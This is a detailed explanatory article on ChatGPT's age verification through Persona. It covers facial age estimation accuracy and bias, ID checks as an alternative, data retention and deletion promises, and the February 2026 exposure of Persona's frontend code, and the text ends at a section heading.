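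Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026) described one such system in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*. They built it to help staff of India's national ID programme spot false ages. It finds the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, then turns and scales each face so that these points are always in the same place. They trained it on 1.45 million photos. Early in training they squared the errors, so an error of ten years counted a hundred times as much as an error of one. Later they reduced the influence of very large errors, which can come from a wrong age in the records. On 283,515 photos of people whose photos were not used in training, the system was still off by 2.94 years on average.

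More training examples can reduce the errors but can't remove them, because two people born on the same day can look years apart due to their genes, way of life or sun exposure. Lighting, camera, pose and expression also affect how old someone looks in a photo.

In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) last updated in August 2025, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran 33 age estimators on 1,991 self-portraits by Noah Kalina, an artist who photographs himself every day. The estimates changed by an average of one to three years from one day to the next, depending on the software. They also tended to be several years too high.

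Only part of the error therefore varies between photos of the same person. A second selfie might help an adult whose first one was badly lit, but probably not one who simply looks young.

### Two kinds of error, and how a buffer trades them

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low. If the software takes one 20-year-old for 18 and another for 23, it is off by two and three years, and the MAE is 2.5 years. Because the MAE is an average, some people get much larger errors. It also doesn't show how many adults the software takes for minors, or how many minors it takes for adults.

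Two figures measure how well a selfie check tells whether someone is 18. One is how often it turns away an adult, called a false rejection, and the other is how often it lets a minor through, called a false acceptance. Testers disagree about which of these is a "false positive", so these names are less likely to be misread.

A service can let fewer minors through by adding a buffer to the legal age, but more adults will then fail. With a three-year buffer, only people whose estimated age is 21 or more pass as 18.

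Suppose, for illustration, that the software's estimates are too high as often as they are too low, that its errors follow the bell-shaped normal curve, and that its MAE is 2.5 years. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the errors, is then about 3.1 years. About two-thirds of the estimates would be within 3.1 years of the true age, and 95 per cent would be within about six, so nearly all 24-year-olds would get an estimate between 18 and 30.

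A 20-year-old is two years over 18, or 0.64 standard deviations. On a normal curve, about 26 per cent of results are at least that far below the middle, so the software would judge about 26 per cent of 20-year-olds to be under 18. The same method gives the other figures in the table.

| Who gets the wrong result | Pass mark 18 | Pass mark 21 | Pass mark 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17-year-olds who pass | 37.5% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
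| 20-year-olds who fail | 26.2% | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| 26-year-olds who fail | 0.5% | 5.5% | 37.5% |
| 30-year-olds who fail | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |

Raising the pass mark from 18 to 21 cuts the share of 17-year-olds who pass from about 38 per cent to 10 per cent. But it raises the share of 20-year-olds who fail from about 26 per cent to 62 per cent. A 26-year-old would probably pass at either mark, and a 30-year-old almost certainly would.

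If a selfie check requires an estimated age of at least 21 as a buffer against passing minors, more accurate software would not help 20-year-olds, because even a perfect estimate would put them below 21. The buffer is therefore fair to young adults only if they have another way to prove their age, such as an ID.

The selfie is weakest for young adults, who are also plausibly the adults ChatGPT most often mistakes for teenagers.

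Real errors are less regular than those in the example. Hanaoka (2025) warned in *FATE*, a set of slides on NIST's tests, that errors can lean in one direction. They also tend to grow with age. Persona reports an MAE of 3.63 years for people aged 25 to 70. At that MAE, about 2.4 per cent of 30-year-olds would fail at a pass mark of 21, instead of the 0.2 per cent in the example.

### How Persona's software did in tests

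Between April and June 2025, the Australian testers sent Persona's software photos of people whose ages they knew, including more than 1,100 selfies of people aged 14 to 23. They compared its estimates with pass marks of 13, 16 and 18, leaving out any buffer to see how the estimates performed without one. These are the results at 18.

| True age | Photos tested | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 135 | 34% passed |
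| 17 | 167 | 53% passed |
| 18 | 360 | 26% failed |
| 19 | 353 | 37% failed |
| 20 | 204 | 25% failed |
| 21 to 23 | 112 | 4% failed |
| 25 and over | 121 | none failed |

The software failed more 19-year-olds than 18-year-olds, even though 19-year-olds are further from the pass mark. The trial's report doesn't explain this, but the mix of faces in the trial may be the reason.

The MAE at each age from 18 to 20 was between 1.4 and 1.7 years, well below the 2.5 in the invented example. The Age Assurance Technology Trial called this good performance for a commercial system. Yet three in ten adults of those ages failed, so a low MAE is little help in predicting whether someone close to the pass mark will pass.

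The testers concluded that reliable age checks need a buffer of at least two to three years, and that people who fall inside it should take another check, such as an ID check. Persona recommends that its clients use a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years, which puts the pass mark at 20.5 or 21 when the legal age is 18. With a pass mark of 21, most adults aged 18 to 20 would probably fail the selfie check.

The results from Australia don't give a failure rate for ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's pass mark isn't public. Persona may also have improved its software since those results.

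### The accuracy figures that Persona and Roblox publish

Persona publishes several MAE figures, and they differ depending on who took part in the test.

| Test | Approximate size | Age group | MAE in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark from an outside partner | 200,000 | 18 to 24 | 2.30 |
| Same benchmark | 200,000 | 25 to 70 | 3.63 |
| UK conformity assessment | 2,000 | 18 to 20 | 1.76 |
| Australian trial | 2,800 | 18 to 20 | 1.51 |

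Persona advertises an MAE of under two years on its product page, *Selfie age estimation*. This fits the British and Australian results for young adults, but in Persona's largest benchmark the MAE was 2.25 years across all ages.

Paravision, an AI company in San Francisco, says that it supplied the age estimation technology for Persona's product in the Australian trial. It also says that it achieved the trial's lowest mean absolute error, 1.56 years, which is about five weeks less than the runner-up's 1.66. Persona notes that the organisers didn't design the trial to rank companies.

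Paravision's software also did well in a smaller British test by the Age Check Certification Scheme, which certifies age-check products. Biometric Update's *Paravision age estimation aces Challenge 25 test in ACCS evaluation* reported that its age estimates were off by an average of 1.37 years among 318 participants, with nobody wrongly estimated to be over 25. This is reassuring about wrongly accepting minors, but it doesn't show how many young adults would have failed the check.

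The games platform Roblox, another of Persona's clients, says that third-party laboratories tested the technology and found an MAE of 1.4 years for users under 18, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. Roblox doesn't name the laboratories in that statement, but Persona's British result for under-18s was 1.41 years, so both figures may come from the same test. Roblox's figure covers only minors, so it doesn't measure accuracy for the adults who need the check in ChatGPT.

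Roblox also concedes that the technology isn't perfect. Users it estimates to be 18 or older can ask to try once more, and those with a valid government ID can use it to correct their age.

### What NIST's tests add

NIST runs the largest public comparison of age estimators. Developers worldwide can submit their software free of charge, and NIST runs it on photos the developers have never seen. The tests began with six algorithms in May 2024 and had grown to 33, from 20 developers, by the August 2025 edition.

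The photos come from US government files and number about eleven million. NIST's *daon_001*, a report card for one of the entrants, describes the four types:

- visa photos from US consular offices in Mexico
- police mugshots from the United States
- application photos, which immigration offices take against a plain background and without glasses
- border photos, which officers take with a webcam, often at an angle or in poor light

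None of these photos are selfies, and the tests leave out much of a real check. Nobody guides the person towards better light or lets them try again, and NIST doesn't test for fake faces in this comparison.

The best results for people aged 18 to 24 in the August 2025 edition were close to Persona's own figures for similar ages. The lowest mean absolute error (MAE) was 1.9 years on mugshots, 2.2 on application photos, 2.4 on border photos and 2.6 on visa photos. The weakest software was off by more than ten years on visa photos, so the choice of supplier matters a lot. The best software has improved since NIST's 2014 study, when its MAE was 4.3 years. By 2024 the best result on the same visa photos was 3.1.

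NIST also tests a rule called "Challenge 25", which some shops use when they sell alcohol. Anyone who looks 25 or older can buy it, and everyone else has to show an ID. On application photos, the best software in August 2025 misjudged 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst misjudged 52 per cent.

The best result has improved slowly since the tests began. The lowest rate in the first edition was 4.7 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. In May 2026 the German company Dermalog had the lowest rate, 1.7 per cent with a margin of one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

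Hanaoka and colleagues also calculated how often adults would fail with higher pass marks. The table gives their results for software from Regula, one of the most accurate entrants, for a legal age of 18.

| Pass mark | Minors aged 13 to 17 who pass | Adults aged 18 to 71 who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Wrongful failures are almost certainly spread unevenly across ages, which the column for adults doesn't show because it gives each year of age the same weight. Ages 18 to 21 make up 4 of the 54 years in that column, or 7.4 per cent, which is close to the 6.9 per cent who failed at a pass mark of 22. Most of the adults who failed were probably under 22. A service could report that 93 per cent of adults pass while it turns away nearly all its 19-year-olds.

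### Has Persona taken part in NIST's tests?

Persona lists NIST among the organisations that have evaluated its age estimation and broader age checks. But the August 2025 edition of NIST's age estimation report includes no software under the name Persona or Paravision.

News reports of three later updates don't mention an entry from Persona either. In January 2026 the new entries came from Yoti and Privately, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. In February they came from ROC and Shufti, and in May from Dermalog, Innovatrics, Cognitec and Entrust. Persona could have submitted software since May.

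Persona's statement may still be accurate, because NIST also tests face recognition and fake-face detection, and Persona doesn't say which evaluation it means. But unless Persona has a newer entry, NIST's age estimation results cover only its competitors. Those results give an idea of what good software can do, but the Australian trial is a better guide to Persona.

### Differences by sex, region and skin tone

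Age estimators make larger errors for some groups than for others. According to Hanaoka, the lowest mean absolute error in NIST's tests in early 2025 was 1.8 years, for men born in Eastern Europe, and the highest was 3.3 years, for women born in East Africa. Errors were generally larger for women than for men. NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity because its files don't include ethnicity.

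The Indian study found a similar gap between the sexes, with a mean absolute error of 3.10 years for women and 2.79 for men. Athar and colleagues found some of the largest differences between the ages of 15 and 20, where they matter most for a pass mark of 18. They suggest that make-up and styling may be partly responsible.

In Persona's largest benchmark, the mean absolute error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 1.90 years for Black women to 2.86 for South Asian men. These figures don't show which group is more likely to fail the check, because they count overestimates as well as underestimates, and an adult whose age is estimated three years too high still passes.

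The Australian results for skin tone illustrate this. The testers sorted photos using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark).

| Skin type | MAE in years | Adults who failed at 18 | Minors who passed at 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | 1.39 | 28% | 14% |
| III and IV | 1.52 | 24% | 17% |
| V and VI | 1.95 | 10% | 23% |

Persona's software was least accurate for people with the darkest skin, but it was less likely to turn away adults in that group, apparently because it tended to give them higher age estimates. This helps adults who have been mistaken for teenagers but weakens protection for minors. The exact differences between groups are uncertain because the darkest group had only 206 photos and the ages in each group may have differed.

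Age estimates for individual people can be badly wrong. Persona reports that its software estimated the age of one 15-year-old Indigenous participant in the trial as 62. The testers also recorded an error of three to four years for a Torres Strait Islander user in a test with the pass mark set at age 13.

### The case against, and the replies to it

McIlroy-Young (2025), in *The Folly of AI for Age Verification*, argues that governments shouldn't accept age checks that rely on AI alone. He expects them to misjudge minorities and poorer people more often, because the training photos may not represent them well and cheap cameras take worse pictures. He also expects users to find ways around the checks, and the software to become less accurate as fashions and hairstyles change. He thinks fixing these problems would cost more than checking government IDs.

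His evidence comes mostly from related technology, such as face recognition and software that monitors students during online exams. It is good reason to look for the same faults in age estimation, but he didn't measure them there.

More recently, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested one of his concerns directly in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*. They digitally made simple changes to children's appearance in photos, then ran the photos through seven models with a pass mark of age 13. In the worst case, the changes turned 61 per cent of correct rejections into passes. The average for the most effective type of change was about 21 per cent, and the most robust model never went above about 7 per cent. The effect was larger for girls than for boys.

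The result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT, because Persona's software wasn't among the seven models, the age threshold was 13 instead of 18, and nobody tested the changes on a real face in front of a camera. Sarridis and colleagues found that the weakness became much smaller when they included a small number of altered photos in the training, so a supplier that knows about it can reduce it.

If minors can get past the selfie check too easily, OpenAI has a reason to raise the pass mark or ask more people for an ID, which may make it harder for adults to prove their age.

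Yoti, a British competitor of Persona, acknowledges in its *Age Estimation White Paper* (2025) that its mean absolute error varies with skin tone and sex. It argues that a suitable pass mark largely evens out these differences, so that similar shares of each group get the right result. This can work for people well above the pass mark, who will pass even if the estimate is a few years off, but it helps a 20-year-old less, because an error of one year can decide the result.

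The gaps may also be narrowing. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that the newest entrants in NIST's tests had smaller differences between groups and lower overall errors.

Yoti says that phone selfies give better results than the photos NIST uses. According to Biometric Update's *New ACCS evaluation of Yoti age estimation shows shows further accuracy gain*, a British test found that Yoti's estimates for 18-year-olds were off by an average of only 1.05 years. NIST's results partly support Yoti's point. In the August 2025 edition, Yoti's most recent software was off by an average of 2.4 years on mugshots but 4.3 on border photos, so the type of photo matters. But this also supports McIlroy-Young, since a user with an old webcam in a dim room may get a picture more like the border photos.

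Persona's software handled the Australian testers' attempts to cheat with a still image or an AI-generated face instead of a live selfie. Roblox staged a demonstration for NBC News in which a nine-year-old in a crude disguise failed to pass as older. Biometric Update remarked that this was not a genuine attempt at deception. A company's own demonstration with one child is also weak evidence.

Nobody has to rely on the selfie alone. Persona advises its clients to ask for an ID when a selfie gives an unclear result, and the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Persona*, a short profile of the company, lists this among the company's strengths. Athar and colleagues tested a similar arrangement. When they used software alone to classify everyone as under 18 or adult, it misclassified 5.7 per cent of minors and 2.4 per cent of adults. When they sent everyone whose estimated age was within 1.8 years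 of 18 to a document check, these error rates fell to 2.2 and 0.8 per cent. Their test covered ages from 0 to 75, so the error rates among young adults alone would be higher.

This answers most of the objection for people who have an ID and are willing to show it. A young adult without one has to rely on the selfie, which is the less reliable of the two checks at that age.

### How an ID check compares

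An ID gives an exact date of birth, so it shows whether someone is 18 even within a day of their 18th birthday. Unlike a selfie estimate, that date doesn't depend on the person's sex or skin tone.

An adult who fails an ID check can often pass with a better picture or another document, but a 19-year-old who looks 17 has no similar way to fix a failed selfie check.

A minor can pass with a forged or borrowed document if the software doesn't catch it, and the software may be worse at catching these than its users assume. In a preview of another story, Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* called the results of a 2025 test by the US Department of Homeland Security "sobering" and said they suggested that most ID validation products were "disastrously ineffective". The article was describing the industry in general, not Persona in particular.

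NIST's early results suggested that estimating age from a photo could be about as effective as checking the date of birth on a document, according to Biometric Update's *NIST finds biometric age estimation effective in first benchmark, coming soon*. But this depended on effective pass marks, and NIST was testing the Challenge 25 rule, which sets the pass mark at 25. That may keep out nearly as many minors as an ID check does, but it also turns away most adults under 25.

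## Who receives the selfie or ID, and how long is it kept?

Persona receives the selfie and any ID, and OpenAI says it gets only a date of birth or an age estimate. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI has set no fixed period for keeping the date of birth, and neither company appears to have published an audit confirming the deletions.

### Who decides what happens to the data

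In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor handles it on the controller's instructions. For example, if a shop hires a payroll firm, the shop is the controller of its employees' bank details and the firm is the processor.

Persona says it is usually the processor and its client is the controller. In its *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 April, Persona tells users to read the client's privacy terms and to send the client any request to see or correct their data. Persona says its clients, as controllers, also decide how long to keep data such as a passport photo, although Persona sets an upper limit.

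Persona is itself the controller for a few services. Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) covers Relay, which confirms a single fact such as a person's age to a business, and Wallet, which stores a verified identity for reuse. It also covers checks for certain partners, including LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. The policy doesn't mention OpenAI, though Persona says it names such partners when it asks users for consent.

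OpenAI says in its privacy policies that the companies it uses for age and identity checks act on its instructions, so OpenAI is almost certainly the data controller for ChatGPT's check. A user who wants to know what happened to her passport photo should therefore ask OpenAI, even though the company says it never received the photo.

### What each company receives

The table combines OpenAI's help page with Persona's general terms for age checks.

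| Item | Persona | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | Receives it | Says it doesn't receive it |
| Photo of the ID | Receives it if the check includes an ID | Says it doesn't receive it |
| Name | Reads it from the ID | Has the name on the account, but says Persona doesn't send one |
| Date of birth | Reads it from the ID | Receives it |
| Estimated age | Calculates it from the selfie | Receives it |
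| ID number | Receives it unless the user covers it | Says Persona doesn't send it |
| Face measurements | Makes them from the selfie and the ID photo | Says Persona doesn't send them |
| Device and location data | May collect the IP address, device type, browser and approximate location | Collects its own when people use ChatGPT |

For a selfie-only check, Persona measures the face to estimate age, and says these measurements can't uniquely identify the person. For an ID check, it measures the face in the selfie and the face on the document to compare them. Persona says it takes face measurements for either check only with the user's express consent.

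Persona may also record how long the user takes and whether they copy and paste. It says it doesn't sell any of this data or use it to train AI.

Persona says three cloud providers may process face data: Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB. Its terms also allow it to share personal data with mobile operators, credit bureaus and fraud-prevention firms, depending on the type of check. ChatGPT's check doesn't obviously require a credit bureau, but OpenAI hasn't published a list of the outside sources it allows Persona to use.

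Under Persona's terms, people who use the service authorise their mobile operator to share information about their account and phone for as long as they remain customers of Persona's client, in this case OpenAI. Persona limits the purpose of this sharing to assessing age, evaluating the device and preventing fraud. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether the ChatGPT check uses mobile operators' data.

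Persona mainly uses data centres in the United States and Germany. Persona says in *Your identity matters. So does your privacy* that its client chooses between storage in the US and the EU. OpenAI doesn't say on the help page which it chose.

### Could OpenAI look at the images?

OpenAI says that it "does not see what you share with Persona". Persona's general product does let the business that requested a check see the user's documents, according to a Persona help page about stored IDs. Persona says elsewhere that some versions of the product limit this access.

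A developer made a similar point about OpenAI's identity check for developers, rather than its age check, in *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Persona's technical documentation describes a function that lets a client's software retrieve the record of an ID check, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has used it.

OpenAI may have had Persona block its access to images from age checks, or it may have access and not use it, and users can't tell which. If OpenAI has access, someone who broke into its Persona account could see images that Persona hadn't yet deleted. Otherwise, the intruder would have to break into Persona's own systems.

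### What OpenAI may do with the result

OpenAI could lift the restrictions knowing only whether the user is at least 18, without a date of birth or an estimated age. An exact date of birth is useful if the user turns out to be 17, because OpenAI moves an account to the adult version when a verified date of birth shows that its owner has turned 18. It is less clear why OpenAI needs an adult's exact date of birth.

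OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (May 2026) and *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026) both have a broad category called "Other Information You Provide", which includes survey answers and information that users give a vendor to establish their age. OpenAI may use personal data to run and improve its services, do research, personalise ChatGPT, prevent fraud, meet legal duties and give users an experience suited to their age.

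OpenAI's policies are less clear on whether it may use a verified date of birth for advertising. In Europe, OpenAI lists which data it uses for personalised ads, with the user's consent. The list includes account information, which covers dates of birth, but not "Other Information You Provide", and OpenAI doesn't explain which category a date from Persona falls into. The US policy lists all categories of data together with all the uses, including personalised ads for people on the Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. It has no separate rule against selecting ads by verified age, but that doesn't show that OpenAI does this.

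OpenAI may also share personal data with its affiliates, with a company that buys OpenAI, and with government authorities when the law requires it. It may share data to prevent fraud or protect people's safety, too. These rules cover personal data in general, so they would include a verified date of birth.

OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps the result of an age check. It keeps personal data as long as it needs the data to provide its services or for other legitimate business purposes. Because it promises not to run age prediction on verified accounts, it presumably keeps at least a record of the result as long as the account exists.

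OpenAI says it removes the data within 30 days if the user deletes the account, except for data it keeps for security, fraud prevention or legal duties. It also keeps a record of the deletion request to show that it complied.

### How the deletion promise has changed

The promises about deletion have varied since the first reports of Persona checks. The February 2026 entry comes from emails by Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, which a security researcher published in full in *the watchers, pt. 2* (celeste, 2026).

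| Date | Promise | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Deletion immediately after verification | PiunikaWeb, reporting the company's promise |
| Early 2026 | Deletion "after verification" | Wording in use at the time |
| February 2026 | For age checks, Persona schedules deletion immediately after completion | Song, in an email to celeste |
| April 2026 | Deletion by default as soon as there is a result, but clients may keep some data longer to deal with fraud | Persona |
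| Current help page | Deletion of the ID or selfie within 7 days after verification | OpenAI |

OpenAI's stated deletion time has gone from immediate to a week, but the practice may not have changed. Song wrote that Persona schedules deletion immediately, and the deletion itself could take longer. Large systems often keep several copies of a file, and seven days may be the time Persona allows for removing them all.

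It is also possible that OpenAI asked Persona to keep the images for a few days, for example to investigate forged IDs. Persona's terms allow this. OpenAI hasn't explained the new wording, so it is safest to assume that images may be kept for up to a week.

The seven-day limit covers only the uploaded ID or selfie. OpenAI doesn't mention face measurements, the name on the ID or device data, so users have to rely on Persona's general terms for these. By default, Persona deletes all personal data as soon as it has a result. A client can ask it to keep certain data longer to deal with fraud, and Persona says this may include the measurements it uses to match a face to an ID. It doesn't mention such an exception for the measurements it uses to estimate age. Persona may therefore keep less data after a selfie-only check, which also reveals less than an ID check to begin with.

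The deletion promise is also unclear for people who don't finish the check. OpenAI counts the seven days from verification, and Persona's default deletion starts once there is a result. Someone who uploads a passport photo but closes the window before taking the selfie has neither. Persona may treat an expired check as completed, but neither company explains this in its terms.

### The one-year and three-year limits

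Much longer retention periods caused confusion in February 2026. Craig, in the news site DL News, quoted the researchers who had examined Persona's exposed code. They asked why OpenAI said it kept face data for "up to a year" when the code indicated a maximum of three years and government IDs seemed to be kept permanently.

Song answered that no client may keep data for more than three years, and that OpenAI's one-year policy takes precedence because it is shorter. He then said that age checks are an exception because they are a sensitive use, and that Persona schedules deletion immediately for them. He didn't directly address the reference to permanent storage, though a three-year maximum for all data would rule it out.

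These figures are consistent if three years is the most that Persona allows any client, one year is OpenAI's limit for checks without a shorter period, and age checks have their own rule. The seven-day period on OpenAI's help page is within all of these limits.

Song didn't say which OpenAI checks the one-year policy covers. The most likely one is the identity check for developers, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025. That check requires a government ID and gives access to advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025).

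OpenAI has a practical reason to keep data from this check for longer. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, so OpenAI or Persona has to keep a record of who has already verified. An age check doesn't need that record, because OpenAI's instructions don't prohibit a person from verifying two accounts.

Still, no published OpenAI document confirms that the one-year policy applies to developers. *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI's current help page for the developer check, gives no retention period. OpenAI states there that the page doesn't cover age verification, which supports treating the two checks separately.

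OpenAI also asks some ordinary users for an ID for compliance and security, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. It gives no retention period for that check either. The seven-day promise applies only to age checks, so users should check whether OpenAI's message asks them to verify their *age* or their *identity*.

### What Persona promises users of other services

Persona has published separate terms for users of some of its other clients, and the retention periods in those terms vary by client and type of check.

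| Type of check | When Persona deletes data | Exceptions it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks in general | All personal data as soon as there is a result | Clients may keep some data to deal with fraud |
| Reddit age checks | All personal information immediately after the process ends | None |
| Roblox checks | Personal data from age checks as soon as there is a result, and face measurements on completion or within 30 days of the last interaction | Fraud and legal duties |
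| Identity checks in general | Face measurements on completion or within three years of the last interaction | Legal duties |

Persona says in its *FAQ* for Reddit users that Reddit is the data controller and that Persona sends it the date of birth from an ID or the estimated age from a selfie. OpenAI describes the same division of roles for ChatGPT, but gives Persona up to seven days to delete the selfie or ID.

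The Roblox terms in Persona's December *Privacy Policy* (2025) are harder to follow because they contain two deletion periods. One clause promises to delete age-check data immediately, and another sets a 30-day period. The 30-day clause also covers identity checks, which may be why the policy includes both.

That clause is nearly identical to one that the developer on OpenAI's forum quoted from Persona's earlier terms. The main difference is the retention period, which is 30 days for Roblox and was three years in the earlier version. This is good evidence for Persona's statement that retention depends on the client, since Persona seems to have changed the length of time and kept the rest of the wording.

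The older clause set a limit only for face measurements, so the developer concluded that Persona kept IDs indefinitely. A missing limit doesn't prove that, and Song has since given three years as the maximum. But Persona's current terms for identity checks still set a maximum only for face measurements and otherwise refer to its clients' instructions.

Persona doesn't seem to have published similar terms for ChatGPT users. Its general terms for age checks probably apply, because OpenAI's check is meant to establish age even when it includes an ID. Persona says that if a client keeps data for longer, users will see this when they consent. The consent screen is worth reading, and a screenshot would help in a later dispute.

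### What remains after deletion

If the nurse verifies with a passport and a selfie on 1 March, and both companies do what they say, Persona will have deleted the images by 8 March. OpenAI will still have her date of birth and the result of the check, along with the name, contact details and ordinary usage records it held before she verified.

Persona should have no personal data left under its default settings. However, if OpenAI has asked it to keep data to deal with fraud, it may still have the user's face measurements in encrypted form. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has asked for this.

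OpenAI doesn't say whether the seven-day limit includes backups. Backups can take longer to clear than the main system, although a careful company would count them when setting a limit. In its Roblox terms, Persona says its suppliers may have access to face measurements to maintain backup copies.

Persona says it may also disclose face measurements in response to a warrant or subpoena, or when the law otherwise requires it. It can't hand over what it has already deleted, so a short retention period protects users better than a promise of confidentiality. If OpenAI receives a lawful subpoena, it may keep data it would otherwise delete. Its record of the nurse's date of birth will probably exist much longer than her passport photo.

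Users can request deletion through Persona's privacy portal. Persona either handles the request or passes it to the client, and warns that some records may have to be kept for legal reasons. It also asks people who contact it not to send a copy of their ID. For a ChatGPT age check, the seven days may well pass before anyone handles the request. A request to OpenAI could still be useful, because OpenAI keeps the date of birth.

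### Has anyone confirmed that Persona deletes the images?

Persona's privacy page lists about ten certifications and standards. Two concern security in general: SOC 2 Type II, for which an outside auditor tests a company's controls over a period of months, and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. Such audits can cover data deletion, but the page gives only the names of the standards, not what the auditors tested or found.

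Persona has also certified that it follows the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, a set of rules for sending Europeans' data to the United States. A reply to the developer's forum post pointed out that the public register listed Persona's verification method as "Self-Assessment", so the certification adds little independent evidence about deletion. A SOC 2 report requires an outside auditor, however, so the reply went too far in concluding that none had ever checked Persona.

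The public has only Song's word for the retention periods in his emails. He gave the researcher a signed statement to support their correspondence, and celeste listed the periods among what outsiders can't verify. Song also argued that Persona has no interest in holding people's data because the liability and possible fines are too great. This is a plausible reason to delete it, but companies also keep data by accident.

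A convincing audit would sample completed ChatGPT checks and, after the seventh day, search Persona's storage, backups and fraud records for the images. It would also test whether OpenAI could open the images before then.

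## What did the exposure of Persona's code in February 2026 show?

The code showed that Persona's software can do far more for its clients than check ages, but it didn't show what Persona had done with any ChatGPT user's selfie or ID. Three security researchers found the code on a test server that anyone could open. Persona says the server contained no customer data, and the researchers reported finding none. The code is not evidence that Persona compared every user's face with watchlists and sent the results to the government, as some news outlets implied, but outsiders can't confirm most of Persona's denials.

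### How the code became readable

Before programmers publish a website's code, a tool usually shortens the names in it, removes the spaces and merges the files. This makes the site load faster but leaves the code almost unreadable. A source map is a file that links the compressed code back to the original so that programmers can trace faults. Anyone who obtains it can read the code much as the programmers wrote it. Source maps cover only the frontend, the part of a program that runs in the user's browser, and not the company's databases or the software on its own servers.

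Neal Harris, Persona's director of security, gave the company's account of the incident in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026). On 4 February a Persona engineer created a test subdomain called "onyx" under a web domain Persona had set aside for government work. The engineer left source maps switched on to make debugging easier. Persona had no clear rule against this on test systems and no automatic scan to detect it.

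L33tz reports in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* that the researchers were originally looking for a way around the age checks on the chat platform Discord. On the afternoon of 16 February, they published a post about 2,456 readable files totalling 53 megabytes. Persona's security team heard about the post at 5:10 pm California time and disabled the subdomain 24 minutes later.

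Song emailed celeste, one of the three, at 4:10 the next morning. He called the source maps an oversight and offered to talk by phone. celeste asked for written answers to the 18 questions in the post and said everything would be published. The two exchanged ten emails in four days. They also discussed threats against junior Persona staff, whose names the researchers had listed after finding them in the code. celeste took the names down.

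On 19 February Song posted screenshots of some of the emails on X. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that he did so because celeste had released his signed statement without context and so fuelled conspiracy theories. celeste later agreed this was a mistake, and published all ten emails by 24 February, the day Persona released its review.

In the review, Harris accepted that the source maps should not have been public. He announced a ban on public source maps, automatic blocking of them, and an end to codenames in public addresses. But he argued that the exposure had revealed nothing new, because every browser that opens Persona's dashboard downloads functionally identical code in compressed form. Anyone can check this part of his account by looking at that code with a browser's developer tools.

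The readable version could still help fraudsters. Someone who learns that the software looks for repeated poses, for example, can change pose between attempts. Harris conceded that Persona disguises its frontend code to make its fraud checks harder to work out, though he said it doesn't rely on this for security.

### What the files contained

The researchers counted 269 possible checks. Many examine documents, phone numbers or devices rather than faces. The table lists the functions that caused the most concern, with their likely purpose and what Persona or OpenAI has said about their use for ChatGPT.

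| Function | Likely purpose | Use for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a selfie with photos of politicians and other public figures | Helping banks identify customers at higher risk of bribery | Song says OpenAI doesn't use it |
| Compare a selfie with photos of people on watchlists | Ruling out people who only share a name with someone listed | Song says OpenAI doesn't use it |
| Search for bad publicity in 14 categories, including terrorism and espionage | Background checks on customers | Not disclosed |
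| Compare apparent age with the age on an ID | Catching borrowed IDs | Not disclosed |
| Look for repeated poses and backgrounds | Finding one person behind several accounts | Not disclosed |
| Search US death records | Catching people who use a dead person's identity | Not disclosed |
| Screen cryptocurrency addresses | Finding links to crime | Not disclosed |
| File reports with US and Canadian financial authorities | Helping banks meet their legal duties | Song says no OpenAI data goes there through Persona |

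Another check has the name "SelfieSuspiciousEntityDetection". According to PiunikaWeb, the code doesn't explain what would make a face suspicious.

Most of this is ordinary for a company that serves banks, and Persona has not hidden it. The company advertises reports on watchlists and bad publicity in *Persona’s FedRAMP® Authorized status expands fraud prevention and identity verification options* (Chang, 2025), a page first published four months before the exposure and since updated. But people who only wanted to prove their age to a chatbot had little reason to read such pages, and many first heard of these functions from the researchers.

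### Why the list doesn't show which checks ChatGPT uses

Persona gives all its clients the same frontend code. Song told celeste that the code covers every feature on the platform, including many that most clients can't use. Each client chooses its checks, and Persona's compliance staff must approve some of the more sensitive ones. Persona said in an update to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) that no client uses all 269 checks.

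This explanation is plausible because it fits Persona's ordinary documentation, and celeste acknowledged that software with many business customers often works this way. The settings that determine which checks run for a particular client are on Persona's servers and not in the source maps, so the files can't show whether a check runs for ChatGPT.

Some of the checks must run, such as the liveness check and the comparison of a selfie with an ID photo. But when celeste asked which checks were active for OpenAI, Song answered only about watchlist screening. He said OpenAI uses no face data for that screening and doesn't use Persona's product for politically exposed persons (politicians, senior officials and their close relations).

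If Song is right, Persona doesn't compare the nurse's selfie with photos of politicians or sanctioned people. She still can't find out which fraud checks Persona runs on her selfie, or whether one of them could mark her face as suspicious.

### The server named openai-watchlistdb

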